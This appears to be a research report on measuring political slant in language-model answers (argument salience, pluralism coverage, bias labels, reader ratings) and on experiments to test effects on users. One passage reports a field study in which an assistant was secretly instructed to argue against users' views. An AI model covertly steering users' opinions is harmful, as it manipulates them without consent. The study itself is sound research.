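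The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The ban on intentional bias would apply to a hidden instruction to favour one party, but less clearly to latent bias, which developers may not intend.

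OpenAI sets its own standard in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. When it published its bias test in 2025, it said the Spec committed it to keeping ChatGPT objective by default while leaving the user in control. The October 2026 revision is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Political neutrality is not one of the five, although a slant that users can't see would be hard to reconcile with transparency or respect for their agency. Under the revision, a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values, but someone who asks a neutral question about the minimum wage has given no instruction about which arguments should come first.

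## Ways to measure emphasis in the text of an answer

To measure emphasis, researchers have to ask the neutral question that paired prompts leave out, then compare the answer with a list of arguments it could have included. They can record which arguments appear, which comes first, how many words each gets, and whether the answer endorses or rejects it.

In an early study, *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Yejin Bang and three colleagues had models write news headlines on political issues. To analyse content, they recorded which frames the headlines used and which people and organisations they mentioned. To analyse style, they measured whether the headlines were favourable or unfavourable to those people and organisations. But a headline has room for only one or two points, so this method can't show how much space a longer answer gives each point. In *Fair or Framed?*,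 Yoo and Shin analysed 10,850 full news articles that seven models wrote on 31 topics. They found a persistent left-leaning bias, and neutral articles were rare even when the models had a balanced set of opinions to work from.

### From a list of arguments to a score

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) presents the most detailed method so far. It defines "argument salience" as how an answer distributes emphasis among the arguments it raises. The list of arguments is ArgKP, an existing dataset on 28 contested topics. A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic, 243 in all, with 127 supporting the proposals and 116 opposing them. The key points on abolishing capital punishment include the claims that executions are irreversible and that they prevent crimes.

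Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan turned each topic into a question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and asked eight models to answer it. Each model answered every question five times with no word limit and five times at each limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, which produced 6,645 answers after some refusals. An LLM grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, then recorded whether each answer asserted each key point on its topic, dismissed it (mentioned it only to rebut it) or left it out.

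The basic measure is how reliably a model asserts an argument:

Presence = answers that assert the argument / answers the model gave

An argument asserted in three of a model's five answers has a presence score of 0.6 for that model. Coverage is the average presence score of all arguments on a topic, then averaged across topics.

The measure of priority is based on which arguments a model keeps when its answers must be short. An argument is "core" (weight 3) if at least three of five answers assert it at each of the four shortest length limits, and "contextual" (weight 2) if they do so at only some of those limits. It is "marginal" (weight 1) if at least one answer asserts it but it never reaches three in five, and "absent" (weight 0) if no answer asserts it.

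Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan adapted this method from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models summarised the same documents at different lengths. The models were very consistent from run to run in what they kept, but their choices matched people's judgements of importance only weakly to moderately. A core argument is therefore one that a model reliably includes, which may not be the one readers consider most important.

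Three more measures describe how an answer treats the arguments it raises. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan apply them only to answers with a limit of 150 words or more, because a very short answer has little emphasis to distribute. The first is elaboration, the share of the answer that each argument receives:

S(a) = d + Σ (l / n)
λ(a) = S(a) / W

Here d is the number of words that express only argument a. A phrase of l words that n arguments share adds l / n words to each. W is the length of the whole answer. Connecting words, hedges such as "might", and arguments outside the list do not count toward any argument.

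Position is the side that the first argument supports. Assertion asymmetry is the change in the balance of space between the two sides when the researchers exclude arguments that the answer dismisses.

To turn these measures into a political lean, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each topic on a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), an economic axis (left to right), both or neither. They describe a model's tilt as an average in which one side counts as positive and the other as negative. The tilts they report for elaboration are too large to be a plain average of such small shares, so they evidently scaled the result by the combined weight of both sides:

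Tilt = (weight on one side − weight on the other) / weight on both sides

On this reading, a tilt of +0.30 means that one side has 65% of the weight and the other has 35%.

### A short answer scored by hand

Suppose the list for a higher minimum wage has three arguments on each side, and a model gives this invented answer:

*Higher minimum wages would raise workers' pay and reduce poverty. Some critics warn of job losses, but most studies find few. Prices could also rise.*

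The answer has 25 words. The first four, "Higher minimum wages would", serve both the pay argument and the poverty argument, so we count two toward each. A single answer can't determine the priority tiers, so we assume that the model's other answers, at the four shortest lengths, produced the tiers shown in the last column.

| Argument | Side | Verdict | Words | Share of answer | Tier and weight |
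|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | For | Asserted | 3 + 4/2 = 5 | 20% | Core, 3 |
| Less poverty | For | Asserted | 2 + 4/2 = 4 | 16% | Contextual, 2 |
| Less public assistance | For | Left out | 0 | 0% | Marginal, 1 |
| Lost jobs | Against | Dismissed | 2 | 8% | Marginal, 1 |
| Higher prices | Against | Asserted | 2 | 8% | Contextual, 2 |
| Small businesses close | Against | Left out | 0 | 0% | Absent, 0 |

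The answer asserts three of the six arguments, so its coverage is 50%. Two of the three are in favour, which gives a coverage tilt of (2 − 1) / 3 = +0.33 toward the increase. The priority weights add up to 6 for the increase and 3 against it, so the priority tilt is (6 − 3) / 9 = +0.33. Arguments in favour take up 9 words and those against take up 4, which gives an elaboration tilt of (9 − 4) / 13 = +0.38. The answer also opens with an argument in favour.

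Without the dismissed argument about jobs, the opposing side has only 2 words, and the balance becomes (9 − 2) / 11 = +0.64. The assertion asymmetry is the difference, +0.25. The phrase "most studies find few" probably weakens the case against the increase more than any other, but it matches nothing on the list, so it adds no words to either side. It affects the measures only by turning the argument about jobs into a dismissed one. Without the phrase, the answer would assert four of the six arguments, two on each side, so the coverage tilt and the assertion asymmetry would both be zero. The elaboration tilt would stay at +0.38.

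### Results for eight models

The list is slightly uneven, with 89 libertarian key points and 83 authoritarian ones, and 41 on the economic left and 36 on the right. A model that treated every key point alike would therefore have a tilt of +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the economic axis. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use these values as their baseline and report each model's gap from it. However, the averages they quote in their text are the tilts themselves, which include the effect of the uneven list.

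| Measure | Axis | Average tilt | Tilt of the list | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Social | +0.30 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Priority | Economic | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Elaboration | Social | +0.23 | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| Elaboration | Economic | +0.31 | +0.06 | +0.25 |

Positive numbers mean libertarian or left. About a third of the average economic tilt in priority comes from the list of arguments, but most of the other tilts come from the models. GPT-4o had the largest economic tilt in elaboration, +0.436. If the tilt works as described above, GPT-4o gave about 72% of the space to left-wing arguments, which make up 53% of the list.

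The distinction between tilt and gap matters most for Grok 4. The results give no clear evidence that it favoured either economic side, although Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan conclude that every model leans left economically on coverage, priority and elaboration. Their conclusion is true of the tilts, but Grok 4's coverage was 0.048 below the baseline, so it leaned slightly right relative to the list. Its gaps on priority (+0.026) and elaboration (+0.098) were smaller than the variation between runs. The other seven models leaned left on all three measures.

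The models opened with a libertarian argument in 62.5% of answers on social topics and with a left-wing argument in 57.3% of answers on economic topics. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument went on to dismiss it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for those that opened with a libertarian one. Assertion asymmetry added an average of 0.07 to the libertarian lean and 0.03 to the left-wing lean, although it moved two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, slightly to the right on the economic axis.

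Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the key points. Depending on the model, 26% to 35% of the key points were not asserted at any of the four shortest limits. Differences in coverage between models mostly reflect the length of their answers. With the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280. When answers were similar in length, the models' coverage was similar.

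Many of these answers also took a stance. Sentences that gave the answer's own conclusion made up between 10% (Grok 4) and 23% (Qwen3.7-Plus) of the words. A question that begins "Should we" invites a verdict, and a writer who reaches one will naturally give more space to the reasons for it. The results therefore don't show how much the models would tilt in answers with no conclusion, such as the two answers on the minimum wage in the first section. It would be useful to score such answers separately.

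### Nine economic topics and one grader

Only 9 of the 28 topics relate to the economic axis: intellectual property, austerity, libertarianism, private military companies, affirmative action, urbanisation, and subsidies for journalism, space exploration and vocational education. None is about tax rates, health insurance or the minimum wage. An answer that emphasises the benefits of space exploration counts as left-wing because the topic is whether to subsidise it. But politicians of both parties have supported public spending on space.

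The baseline also doesn't correct for an imbalance in the proposals. In six of the nine economic topics, the side in favour of the proposal is left-wing. A model that always started with a reason in favour would open on the left about 67% of the time, more often than the models did, so the 57.3% figure isn't evidence of a lean to the left. A general habit of favouring proposals would also push the economic coverage, priority and elaboration scores to the left. The social results are less open to this objection, because the proposals are libertarian in 10 topics and authoritarian in 9.

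The axes also don't match American party lines, so a libertarian tilt can't be read as a tilt toward the Democrats. Abolishing the right to bear arms counts as authoritarian, so an answer that dwelt on gun deaths would move a model away from the libertarian side, even though Democrats stress gun deaths more than Republicans do.

The grader agreed with two human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other. The annotators labelled 200 pairs of answers and key points without seeing the grader's verdicts. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 0.90 and 0.89 between the grader and each annotator, and 0.85 between the two annotators. Most of the disagreements involved dismissed arguments. When the grader marked an argument as dismissed, one annotator agreed only 80% of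 the time and the other 82%.

The word counts behind elaboration had a weaker check, in which annotators saw the grader's labels and judged them correct in 88–89% of sentences. People who start from somebody else's labels may overlook mistakes they would not have made themselves. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a grader's errors favour one side. A grader that missed right-wing arguments slightly more often than left-wing ones could create a tilt in the results and still agree with people about 90% of the time.

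Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured only the text, so their results can't be used to estimate changes in readers' opinions. They released their code and data so that others could study the effect on readers.

### Whether people find their own view in an answer

A list of views written by experts or debaters may omit some that ordinary people hold. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had members of the public supply the views instead. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as reasonable in public debate.

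The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own opinion, then rated how well answers from eight models represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers sorted people into groups according to their votes and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4:

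Coverage = viewpoints the answer represents / all viewpoints on the question

Another version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6 = 0.33 if every viewpoint counted equally, but 0.66 with weights. Choosing between the versions therefore means choosing whether the baseline is the number of viewpoints or the number of people who hold them.

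The models scored 0.39 on average when every group counted equally and 0.48 when groups were weighted. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have had a weighted score of 0.52, better than every model except DeepSeek V3. The best answers from all eight models together covered only 69% of the viewpoints. These figures may partly reflect a strict cut-off, because a group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as unrepresented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that ratings in the largest groups may be noisier.

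This method is good at finding omissions, because people know whether their own view is missing. But a low rating doesn't show whether the answer left out the person's view, gave it half a sentence or rebutted it. The method also ignores the order in which an answer presents different views.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that researchers must also ask whether the views in an answer are valid, and check who supplied and approved the reference list of views. Coverage alone does not penalise a model for padding its answer with views that nobody holds. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) builds its list by breaking real discussions into single claims. Models covered fewer of those claims when they had information about the user's beliefs, so users who reveal their views may see fewer alternatives.

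### Labels for different kinds of bias

Researchers can also ask graders to label the kinds of bias in an answer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used four labels based on OpenAI's test. Structural bias means treating one position as the only defensible one and ignoring trade-offs. Framing bias covers loaded contrasts and hedging one side more heavily than the other. Selection bias means leaving out one side's facts or arguments while giving the other's. Normative bias means making moral judgements or recommendations that go beyond the evidence.

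Thirteen models commented on short news items that contained evidence for both left- and right-leaning positions. Some prompts also stated the user's political group, opinion, or both. Three LLM graders labelled each response by majority vote.

| What the model knew about the user | Structural bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
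| Both | 49% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues say that when users gave only their political group, the answers appeared balanced and their bias was harder to detect. Their figures only partly support this. Selection bias more than doubled in those answers, but it rose even more when users gave an opinion.

Unlike OpenAI's grader, these graders were given the news item, so they could check for omissions against a fixed set of facts. But the labels are all-or-nothing, so an answer that omits one minor fact counts the same as one that omits a whole side. The models were also instructed to give an opinion on the news item, which encourages one-sided answers, so the rates don't apply to ordinary requests for information. In a sample of 100 responses, the graders' stance scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.63), but that comparison doesn't test the four labels.

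### Slant as readers see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant.

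Readers may notice combinations of omission, order and wording that a checklist misses. One answer on the death penalty, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it left-leaning. Because the answer openly took a side, the rating doesn't show whether they noticed the omissions. Readers are also unlikely to notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it, so reader ratings are weakest where a slanted answer might have the most influence.

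When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers rated the answers less biased and higher in quality. Those answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". A model could therefore improve its rating partly by sounding careful, without changing which arguments it includes.

Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that LLM graders often disagree with the public about how slanted an answer is. This is a serious objection to graders that give an overall bias score. It applies less to Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's grader, which only decides whether a particular claim appears in a text. Human annotators mostly agree on that question.

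The methods can also rank the same company's models differently. In Hall's study from late summer 2025, the public rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Under Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's measures, Grok 4 was the least left-leaning model on economic topics. The two studies used different questions, and the public may have been reacting to Grok's stances on social issues. Still, a company could truthfully cite whichever result suited it.

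Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ratings and found that models with better coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, readers may all see a short, noncommittal answer as neutral even though it represents almost none of their views.

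### Choosing a baseline

The measured slant of an answer depends on the baseline. Suppose an answer gives 70% of its argument space to one side. That is 20 percentage points too much if both sides should get equal space. If space should match expert opinion and 80% of experts support that side, it is 10 points too little. If space should match public opinion and the public is split 55 to 45 in that side's favour, it is 15 points too much. If the baseline is a Wikipedia article that also gives that side 70%, the answer has no slant. Readers might still call the answer biased or neutral for reasons that have little to do with space.

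Equal space is the easiest rule to apply and to explain. It works reasonably well for disagreements about values, such as whether the state should ever kill, but badly when the arguments are factual and the evidence strongly favours one side. ArgKP includes the claims that capital punishment saves the state money and that it wastes resources. American studies have generally found that capital cases cost more than comparable cases without the death penalty, so an answer that gave both claims equal weight would mislead the reader. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan state that they measure how a model allocates emphasis, not whether the arguments it emphasises are sound. The tilts they found may therefore partly reflect better evidence on one side, and their method can't measure how much.

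Expert opinion is a better guide for factual claims. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but they have no special authority on whether a given fall in poverty would justify those losses. It is also unclear whether a view held by 80% of experts should get 80% of the words in an answer.

Public opinion has democratic appeal as a baseline, but it can be wrong about facts, changes over time, and differs between countries that use the same assistant. An answer that followed it would also give minority views little space, even when they are well argued. Wikipedia, the baseline that Shu and colleagues used, is convenient because it supplies a finished text, but its editors also choose what to emphasise.

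Readers' judgements matter for trust, but Hall told Harrison that people may see a factually incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that contested political questions have no ground truth, and that models should lay out the trade-offs when values conflict but give a plain answer when the evidence is overwhelming. His example of excessive balance is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. His proposal is difficult to apply because the two sides often disagree about which questions the evidence has settled.

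*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, because people disagree about what it means, and training data, algorithms and users' own behaviour all introduce bias. But following the philosopher Joseph Raz, the paper treats neutrality as a matter of degree and proposes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views or disclose its bias. Other techniques apply to a whole system, and one relies on users being able to choose among models with different leanings.

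Each technique has drawbacks. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises tests of nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusal got a perfect score for safety but did badly on usefulness, while presenting several views was fair but risked giving users too much information. The paper also cites John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, since any institution influences which views flourish. Likewise, a developer can aim to favour nobody and follow an even-handed procedure, and the assistant's answers may still move opinion in one direction.

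If neutrality is a matter of degree, it is more useful to report results against several baselines than to give a single verdict of "biased" or "unbiased", which has little meaning. A lean that appears against every baseline is much better evidence than one that depends on a particular list. Comparisons between models, or between versions of the same model, are also more reliable than absolute scores. For example, GPT-4o's economic tilt in elaboration was 0.275 higher than Grok 4's. The slight imbalance in the number of left- and right-wing key points can't explain that difference, because both models were scored against the same list. The comparison still depends on which arguments the list contains.

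### What each test can detect

No single test covers every channel. In the table below, "yes" means a test scores the channel directly. "Partly" means the channel can affect a broader score or the test captures only some of it. "If repeated" means researchers would have to run the test again with different information about the user. "Topic counts" means counts of issues, parties and topics in studies such as Geiß's and *Narrowing the Horizon*. The table omits questionnaires because their fixed options exclude nearly all of these channels.

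Argument salience is best at measuring omission, order and space. It can't detect the choice of issues, because the question fixes the subject. It detects only some differences in wording: it would register a dismissal, but not the difference between "required" and "mandated". For accumulation, the tests can at most show that the same lean recurs across many answers, not how it affects someone who reads those answers over several months.

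| Channel | Topic counts | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's paired prompts | Argument salience | Overton benchmark | Four bias labels | User ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue choice | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Omission | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Order | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Space | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
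| Wording | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Personalisation | If repeated | Partly | If repeated | If repeated | If repeated | Yes | If repeated |
| Accumulation over many answers | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

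## Experiments that could measure effects on users' attitudes

Four experiments could test whether the emphasis in an assistant's answers changes users' attitudes. They are ordered from least to most like ordinary use, and each step toward ordinary use makes it harder to tell which feature of the answers caused any change.

| Experiment | Treatment | Comparison | Main outcome | Effect it identifies | Main weakness |
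|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | Written answers in which omission, order, space and wording favour one side | Answers in which the same feature favours the other side | Opinions and weights on considerations | Average effect of each channel | Researchers choose the question and the size of the slant |
| Conversation | An assistant's default behaviour | The same assistant with a rebalancing instruction; web search | Opinions and issue priorities | Effect of the default compared with each alternative | It can't show which part of a conversation mattered |
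| Own accounts | Memory or a rebalancing instruction, for several weeks | Similar accounts without it | Opinions and issue priorities over time | Effect of the setting in ordinary use | Politics seldom comes up |
| Panel | Payment to ask an assistant about politics, for several months | Payment to search for political information; no payment | Opinions, priorities and behaviour | Effect of encouragement, and of the use it causes | Few people may change their habits |

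### A factorial experiment on written answers

Each participant would read one answer to a neutral question, such as what would happen if Congress raised the minimum wage. Researchers would start with three arguments for the increase and three against, then independently vary which side has one argument omitted, which side comes first, which side gets about two-thirds of the space, and which side's preferred terms the answer uses. This makes 16 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The two-thirds share is close to the average economic tilt that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found in real answers.

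This design uses participants efficiently because the same people would serve in the comparisons for order, omission, space and wording. To estimate the effect of order, for example, researchers would compare all participants whose answer opened with the case for the increase with all those whose answer opened with the case against it. Adding a balanced answer would show how far each slant moves readers on its own.

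The effect of omission is hard to interpret because leaving out an argument usually leaves out a fact too, so the effect could come from emphasis or from missing information. To separate the two, researchers could show a randomly chosen half of participants the same six facts on a separate page before the answer. Any effect of omission on this group would come from emphasis, since they would have just seen the omitted fact. The other half would skip the fact page, as real users do. If omission had a much larger effect on them, most of its influence would come from missing information.

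Before the experiment, a separate group of Democrats and Republicans would read the answers and say whether each one recommended raising the minimum wage. Researchers would rewrite any answer that many readers thought took a stance. They should keep answers that readers found only slanted, since removing those would leave only the weakest versions. They also need to compare the facts across versions. In a chatbot experiment described by PsyPost (2026), researchers mapped the core arguments in every message and confirmed that the groups received the same claims in different styles.

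The result would depend on the subject, so the experiment should cover several, including some that few people know about. The setting also limits the experiment, because participants would read an answer to a question they did not ask, and might read it more carefully than they would at home.

### Why one feature is hard to vary alone

Randomly assigning texts doesn't guarantee that the intended feature caused the effect. An answer with more about job losses may also sound gloomier, and readers may respond to the gloom. Fong and Grimmer (2023) reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, the feature being studied could have varied along with another feature of the text. 97% of the experiments used only one text per condition, so their results might not hold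 for differently written texts. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of each text. For the minimum wage experiment, several writers could each write all 16 answers.

People can also do the editing. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote political arguments and others edited them to change only how much intellectual humility they expressed. Readers made 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts, and found the humbler arguments less aggressive but also less informative and persuasive. Anyone can check such edits by comparing the two texts. The method should work well for studying order and wording, but less well for space, because an editor who gives an argument more words usually has to say more about it.

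Whether an experiment needs to isolate a feature's effect depends on the question. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish a feature's natural effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) draws a similar line between the effect of documents that have a feature and the effect of the feature itself. Random assignment is enough to measure the natural effect. A developer who wants to know whether default answers sway users needs only that, but one deciding whether to fix the order or the wording needs the isolated effects.

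Researchers can also adjust statistically, using a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers and then comparing texts whose numbers are similar. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain that a crude list misses features such as tone, while a detailed one also records the treatment, so no text with the treatment looks similar to any text without it. They remove information about the treatment from the numbers before adjusting. However, when Tierney and colleagues tested several adjustment methods on data where they knew the true effect, methods based on word counts came closer to it than those based on language models.

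In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) generate texts with an open model and use the model's internal representations to adjust for features other than the treatment. They assume that researchers could change the treatment feature without changing the others. Omitting an argument and varying the space it gets violate this assumption, because an omitted argument always gets zero words. The effect of space therefore has to be estimated from answers that include the argument.

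To link text scores to opinions, researchers could collect several hundred real default answers, score each one for argument salience and show each to a random group of readers. The simplest model is a straight line:

Shift in opinion = a + b × tilt

Here a, which need not be zero, is the shift in opinion after an answer with no tilt, and b is the additional shift for each unit of tilt. If b were 0.10 standard deviations, an answer with a tilt of +0.30 would move opinion by 0.03 standard deviations more than an untilted one. Estimating b precisely requires many answers as well as many readers, because answers with the same tilt can differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues provide a measure of how much the unmeasured language would have to explain before an estimated effect could change sign.

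Researchers who try several scores may also choose one that fits the data by chance. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) recommends splitting the data, using one part to develop the score and the other to estimate its effect.

### Conversations with default, rebalanced and search conditions

In the conversation experiment, participants would research a few subjects for 15 to 20 minutes, asking their own questions. One group would use an assistant with its default behaviour. Another would use the same model with a hidden instruction to check each answer against a list of arguments and add any that were missing, without making the answer longer or adding a verdict. A third group would use a search engine with AI summaries switched off.

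The rebalanced group would help explain results like those of Luettgau and colleagues, who found similar shifts among chatbot and search users. If the default assistant and the web lean the same way, their users should end up with similar opinions that differ from those of the rebalanced group. If neither leans much, all three groups should have similar opinions. The interpretation still depends on who wrote the list of arguments, so researchers could randomise between two lists from different sources.

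The experiment can't show which part of a conversation changed someone's mind, because users help create what they read. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical therapist and internet troll who are each given a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll makes it worse. Both had the same treatment, so comparing their conversations would mostly reveal differences between the two people. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't compare users whose conversations happened to be one-sided with users whose conversations were balanced. Random assignment does identify the effect of giving someone the default assistant, including all the conversations that follow.

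Researchers could partly address this problem by using each participant's opening message, which the assistant has not yet influenced. They could generate both a default and a rebalanced reply to every opening message and score both. If emphasis affects opinions, the gap in opinion between the groups should be largest among participants whose two replies differ most.

### Memory and rebalancing in people's own accounts

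The account experiment would recruit people who already use an assistant. With their permission, a browser extension like the one in the Princeton audit would change a setting for a random half of them. It could switch memory off, or add a standing instruction to cover the main arguments on each side. The other half would get a harmless, unrelated instruction as a control, like the memory about a houseplant that Hagar gave some models.

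Researchers have already randomised chatbot memory outside politics. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions for one group, received each participant's questionnaire answers for another, and retained nothing for the rest.

The closest political precedent is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant and randomised 3,160 registered voters after four weeks of ordinary use. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the voters used a version with a hidden instruction to argue briefly against their view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Their opinions moved 0.034 standard deviations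 toward the assistant's side (95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069). In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

This result suggests that an account experiment should be able to detect very small effects, but it doesn't estimate the effect of emphasis, because the assistant argued for a side. A rebalancing instruction would probably change each answer less than an instruction to argue, although it would apply to every political subject instead of just one.

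Much of the difficulty was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose it because it relates to work and money, and midway through they added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up. Even so, 40% of the treated participants never saw basic income mentioned. Only 1,501 of the 202,521 conversations in the treatment period concerned the midterms, about one for every two participants in eight weeks.

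Switching memory off also makes an assistant less useful, so some people will use it less or switch memory back on. Researchers should keep these people in their original group, because excluding them might leave two groups that differ in ways unrelated to memory.

### A panel that lasts for months

A longer experiment could test whether regular use of an assistant changes people's politics. Researchers can encourage a random group to adopt one, though they can't make them do so. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) followed 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged one group to follow five progressive-minded social media creators from August to December 2024. With quizzes worth $20 every two weeks as an incentive, participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. The policy attitudes of the group encouraged to follow progressive-minded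 creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those of a group encouraged to follow non-political creators.

That comparison group became more conservative than people who got no encouragement, most likely because the quizzes increased its use of social media at a time when right-leaning content was prominent. A comparison with the untreated group alone would have mixed the effect of the creators with the effect of extra social media use.

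A panel on assistants would need similar groups. Researchers could pay one group to ask an assistant two political questions a week and another to look up two with a search engine. A third could ask the assistant about cooking or travel, and a fourth would have no task. Comparing the first two would separate the assistant's effect from the effect of thinking about politics more often.

Some people will ignore the encouragement, and some in the other groups will use an assistant anyway. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as the researchers assigned them, whatever people then did. The complier effect is the average effect on people whose use changed because of the encouragement:

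Complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in the share exposed

In the basic income experiment, assignment raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by this share gives a complier effect of about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 (Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from unrounded figures). The division also roughly doubles the uncertainty, so the larger estimate isn't more certain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to report the assignment effect and the complier effect separately because they answer different questions.

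The division is valid only if encouragement affects opinions solely through exposure and doesn't cause anyone to use the assistant less. The first condition could easily fail in the panel, because someone paid to ask about politics might also start reading a newspaper. Encouragement might also make existing users ask more often without creating many new users, and researchers using the formula would then attribute the whole effect to the few new ones. Complier effects also don't measure how an assistant affects people who would use one, or refuse to, whatever the researchers offered.

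### What to measure besides opinions

To measure agenda-setting, researchers should ask people to name the most important issue facing the country in their own words, before any other political question reminds them of one. In the panel and the account experiment, researchers could also record which subjects people later ask about on their own.

Experiments would need separate questions to measure how much weight participants give each consideration. After an answer about the minimum wage, participants could rate how important poverty and job losses are to the decision, how good or bad each would be, and how likely each is. Emphasis should change the ratings of importance, while persuasion would change the others. To avoid relying on these ratings alone, researchers could also infer the weights from participants' choices between pairs of invented policies with different effects on poverty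 and jobs. Asking participants to list arguments for each side would show whether they still thought of an argument that the answer had omitted.

Questions about perceived slant should come last, since they reveal what the study is about. Velez and colleagues found that even their restrained instruction led people to rate the assistant as 0.12 standard deviations more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it. Rebalancing could still affect trust if it lowered perceived slant without changing opinions.

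Behaviour is harder to change than survey answers, and harder to fake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) analysed petitions and donations separately from attitudes, using real petitions in the UK. In the study of social media creators, encouraging participants to follow progressive creators raised donations to liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points. The researchers also checked turnout in voter files and found no sign of an effect.

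### How many participants are needed

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For two equal groups, the required number of people in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. GPT-4o's default history summaries had an effect of d = 0.14 on readers, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 800 people per group. Detecting d = 0.05 takes about 6,300 per group.

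Measuring people's opinions before the treatment as well as after it can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If the two measures have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r².

| Effect (d) | No earlier measure | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 800 | 600 | 410 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 4,700 | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 39,300 | 29,400 | 20,000 | 7,500 |

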